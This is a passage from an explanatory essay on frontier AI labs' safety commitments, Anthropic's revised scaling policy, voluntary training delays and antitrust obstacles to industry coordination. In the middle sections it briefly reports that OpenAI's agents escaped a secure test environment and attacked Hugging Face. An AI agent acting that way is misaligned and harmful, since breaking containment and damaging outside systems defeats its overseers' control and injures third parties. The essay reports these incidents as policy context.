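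It gave other reasons too. It had expected clear thresholds that would persuade governments and rivals to act, but in practice it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the protections it might need later were also more than a single company could achieve alone. For example, the research institute RAND has called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

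A promise to pause until those protections are ready matters most when they are hard to build, so the difficulty is a poor reason to drop it. The argument about rivals is better, but it depends on how they would respond to a pause. If they would continue at the same speed, the world would get equally dangerous models and have one fewer careful developer. If they are hurrying partly to keep up with Anthropic, a pause would slow them down too. Amodei's remark that a leading company accelerates the field gives some support to this second possibility.

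Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises can be trusted. This loss of trust is an indirect harm of the policy change, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate only if they can believe each other.

Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its leading competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. Neither promise applies if, for example, four companies are close together and one of Anthropic's competitors is the only careless one. This may well be the usual situation, since Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

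In return, the public gets the risk reports, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Version 3.0 requires outside review of the reports themselves only if a report covers a model that could roughly double the speed of AI progress and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running trials of the process. California and New York had made much the same exchange when they dropped their proposed bans on risky releases but kept the duty to publish.

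### Companies that waited anyway

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

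The two choices in the game differ by six weeks, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from most customers between April and July. OpenAI also paused training after its agents had done damage. In late September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

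One explanation is that the payoffs have changed. If hurrying adds a 5 percent chance of an accident that would cost the company 40, the expected loss is 2, the same as the penalty in the game. Careful testing then becomes the better choice even if nobody enforces it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer made such an accident much easier to imagine. Amodei names it as one of two events that changed his mind about speed, the other being AI's growing ability to build its own successors. This kind of penalty doesn't need a regulator to measure testing time, but it covers only the damage that the company would pay for.

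The delays are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, though most of the information about them comes from the companies. Amodei described Anthropic's delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when it had investors and customers to impress. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic can also end a voluntary delay at any time, for example when a rival announces a better model.

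### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Both companies in the game would be better off if they agreed to test for eight weeks. American antitrust law makes such a deal risky, because it forbids many agreements between competitors to compete less. To customers, this one would look rather like a cartel, because both companies would earn more while everybody waited six weeks longer for a better product.

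In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and suggested that the government grant a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

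Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs object to what they call replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to one company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

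An essay and some approving replies seem weak evidence of a secret agreement, and the suit may fail. It could still discourage cooperation, because companies' lawyers will worry about the next suit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives a possible example. American developers were not working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models' abilities, although all of them would benefit.

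OpenAI's Sam Altman disagreed that the law was much of an obstacle. He welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said companies could begin cooperating without waiting for an exemption or a new law. He is probably right about some kinds of cooperation. For example, two companies can share a method for detecting dangerous biological knowledge without either having to sell less or release later. An agreement on the pace of development is much harder to defend, but it is the one that would remove the pressure to release before rivals do.

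Congress could create a "safe harbour", a category of cooperation that the law expressly permits, as it has for companies that share information about cyberattacks. An article in Lawfare suggests a milder step that needs no new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, could announce that they would weigh the benefits of honest safety research against any harm to competition instead of treating such research as automatically illegal. In February 2026, the two agencies asked for comments on their guidance on cooperation between businesses, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, urged them to protect cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

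The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.
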